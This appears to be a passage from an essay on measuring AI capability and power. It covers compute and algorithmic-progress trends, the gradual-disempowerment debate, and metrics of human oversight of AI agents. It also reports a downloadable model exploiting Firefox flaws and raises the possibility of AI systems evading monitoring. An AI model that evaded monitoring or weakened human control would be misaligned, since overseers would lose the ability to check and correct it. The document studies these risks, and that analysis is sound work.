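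The best data on destructive capacity concern computer security. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Yet *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls cover only three months and probably couldn't detect a few serious attacks. As with nuclear weapons, the rate of harm is a poor measure of how much harm someone could do.

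### Why energy and computing power are weak guides

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for training and running models, has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

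A comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" means the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The finding is still strong evidence that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to its capability. Kaplan also has evidence from models' scores at predicting text, which developers measure after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical prediction scores but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. The difference came largely from later training, in which models practice solving problems. That training also takes computing power, so these comparisons are better evidence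 of the prediction score's limits than of how much of the gain was algorithmic.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next. At that pace, the compute required falls by 90 percent in about 15 months, whereas ironmakers took centuries to reduce the charcoal they needed by a similar proportion.

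Computation per unit of energy and capability per unit of computation are both rising quickly, so a data center's energy use could stay constant while the systems inside it became far more capable. Energy capture also understated human power when engines became more efficient, but that error was small by comparison.

The rate at which algorithms improve is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold a year and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. Over two years, the earlier rate would reduce the compute required by a factor of 9, and the newer rates would reduce it by a factor of 256 to 3,600. In small experiments reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han found that better training data raised efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025 and better models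 raised it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or less than twofold a year.

Small experiments may miss much of the gain from new methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, some algorithmic progress helps only because developers have more chips. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, most of which clearly didn't go into a single training run.

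Computing power is thus a better guide to which of two rivals is ahead at a given time than to how much AI has improved over several years, because rivals at the same time often know similar methods. But comparing rivals this way can still fail if one keeps an important discovery secret.

### Resources used and resources directed

The resources an AI system uses can differ greatly from those it directs. Cattle have more total mass than people but control almost nothing, and data centers could similarly grow to use a large share of the world's electricity while people still made all the important decisions. Energy use can also understate an AI system's power. At 91,507 agents per megawatt, each agent uses about 11 watts, compared with 242 watts for a forager, yet an agent that approves a company's payments could direct millions of dollars a day.

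An AI system can direct resources without controlling them. A bank employee who approves loans directs a great deal of money, but the bank sets the rules, checks the results and can dismiss the employee. An AI system in the same job has little power over others as long as the bank keeps the same control over it. It has much more if nobody at the bank understands its decisions, or if the bank would fail without it.

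### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control in this second way without any AI system seizing power. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeated them. If AI systems can do all this more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and strikes or tax revolts will put much less pressure on them.

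Changes in one system could speed up changes in the others. A company that earns more by replacing its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying for favorable laws, and AI-written media can help make those laws popular. A company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind its competitors. Total output could rise while these changes took place.

The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. This gives the argument some support, but the outcome isn't inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

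The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that gradual disempowerment would happen if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People could then ask their AI systems to protect their interests and warn them of bad outcomes. Greenblatt worries more that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else. Kulveit has answered similar objections by pointing out that they tend to move the problem from one institution to another. Objectors appeal to the state when asked how people would keep their influence over the economy, and to voters or culture when asked about the state, although AI would be changing all of these at once.

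The dispute is mainly about whether ownership and votes would still protect people whom nobody needed as workers. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to 3 million in 1960 as tractors replaced them, but these animals owned nothing and couldn't vote. Retired people do little paid work and keep their property and influence, but they live in societies that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire. So neither case settles what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed. Greenblatt's condition would help a great deal, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to give AI systems more authority than rivals do.

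Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Data on labor's share of national income already exist and cover part of the question, but that share can also fall for reasons other than AI, such as rising rents or monopoly profits.

### What a measure of control could count

One possible measure is the share of decisions that AI systems take without human approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from customers' use of its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard. People appeared to be involved less often in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest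 ones (87 percent).

The data cover only Anthropic's models and end in early 2026. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a person reviewed the results later.

Approval rates can also be a misleading measure of human control. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to supervise the work as it happens instead of approving each step in advance, so a fall in approvals does not necessarily mean that people have lost control. And a person who approves every request without reading it has very little control.

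A count of decisions should also give more weight to important ones. Suppose people approve 9,900 purchases of $10 each, while an AI system makes 100 purchases of $100,000 each on its own. People approve 99 percent of the purchases but only about 1 percent of the spending.

Another possible measure is how easily people can reverse what an AI system has done. Anthropic classified only about 8,000 of the actions in its sample, or 0.8 percent, as irreversible. But many reversible actions can add up to an irreversible change. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its staff can change any day's schedule, but it can't easily stop using the system if everyone who knew how to make a schedule has left. The hospital could measure its dependence on the system by switching it off for a day and recording the delays and errors, though organizations rarely publish such tests.

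Weber's definition of power suggests a stricter test of whether a person or an AI system prevails when the two conflict. Interruption rates show how often people step in, but not whether the system then does what they want. A system that can evade monitoring could also make every other measure look reassuring. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to test models' ability to escape monitoring, as well as their capabilities and their role in developing new AI systems.

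Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly measuring how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published initial figures from its own operations and plans to let outside evaluators check them. Outsiders may still see only part of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them.
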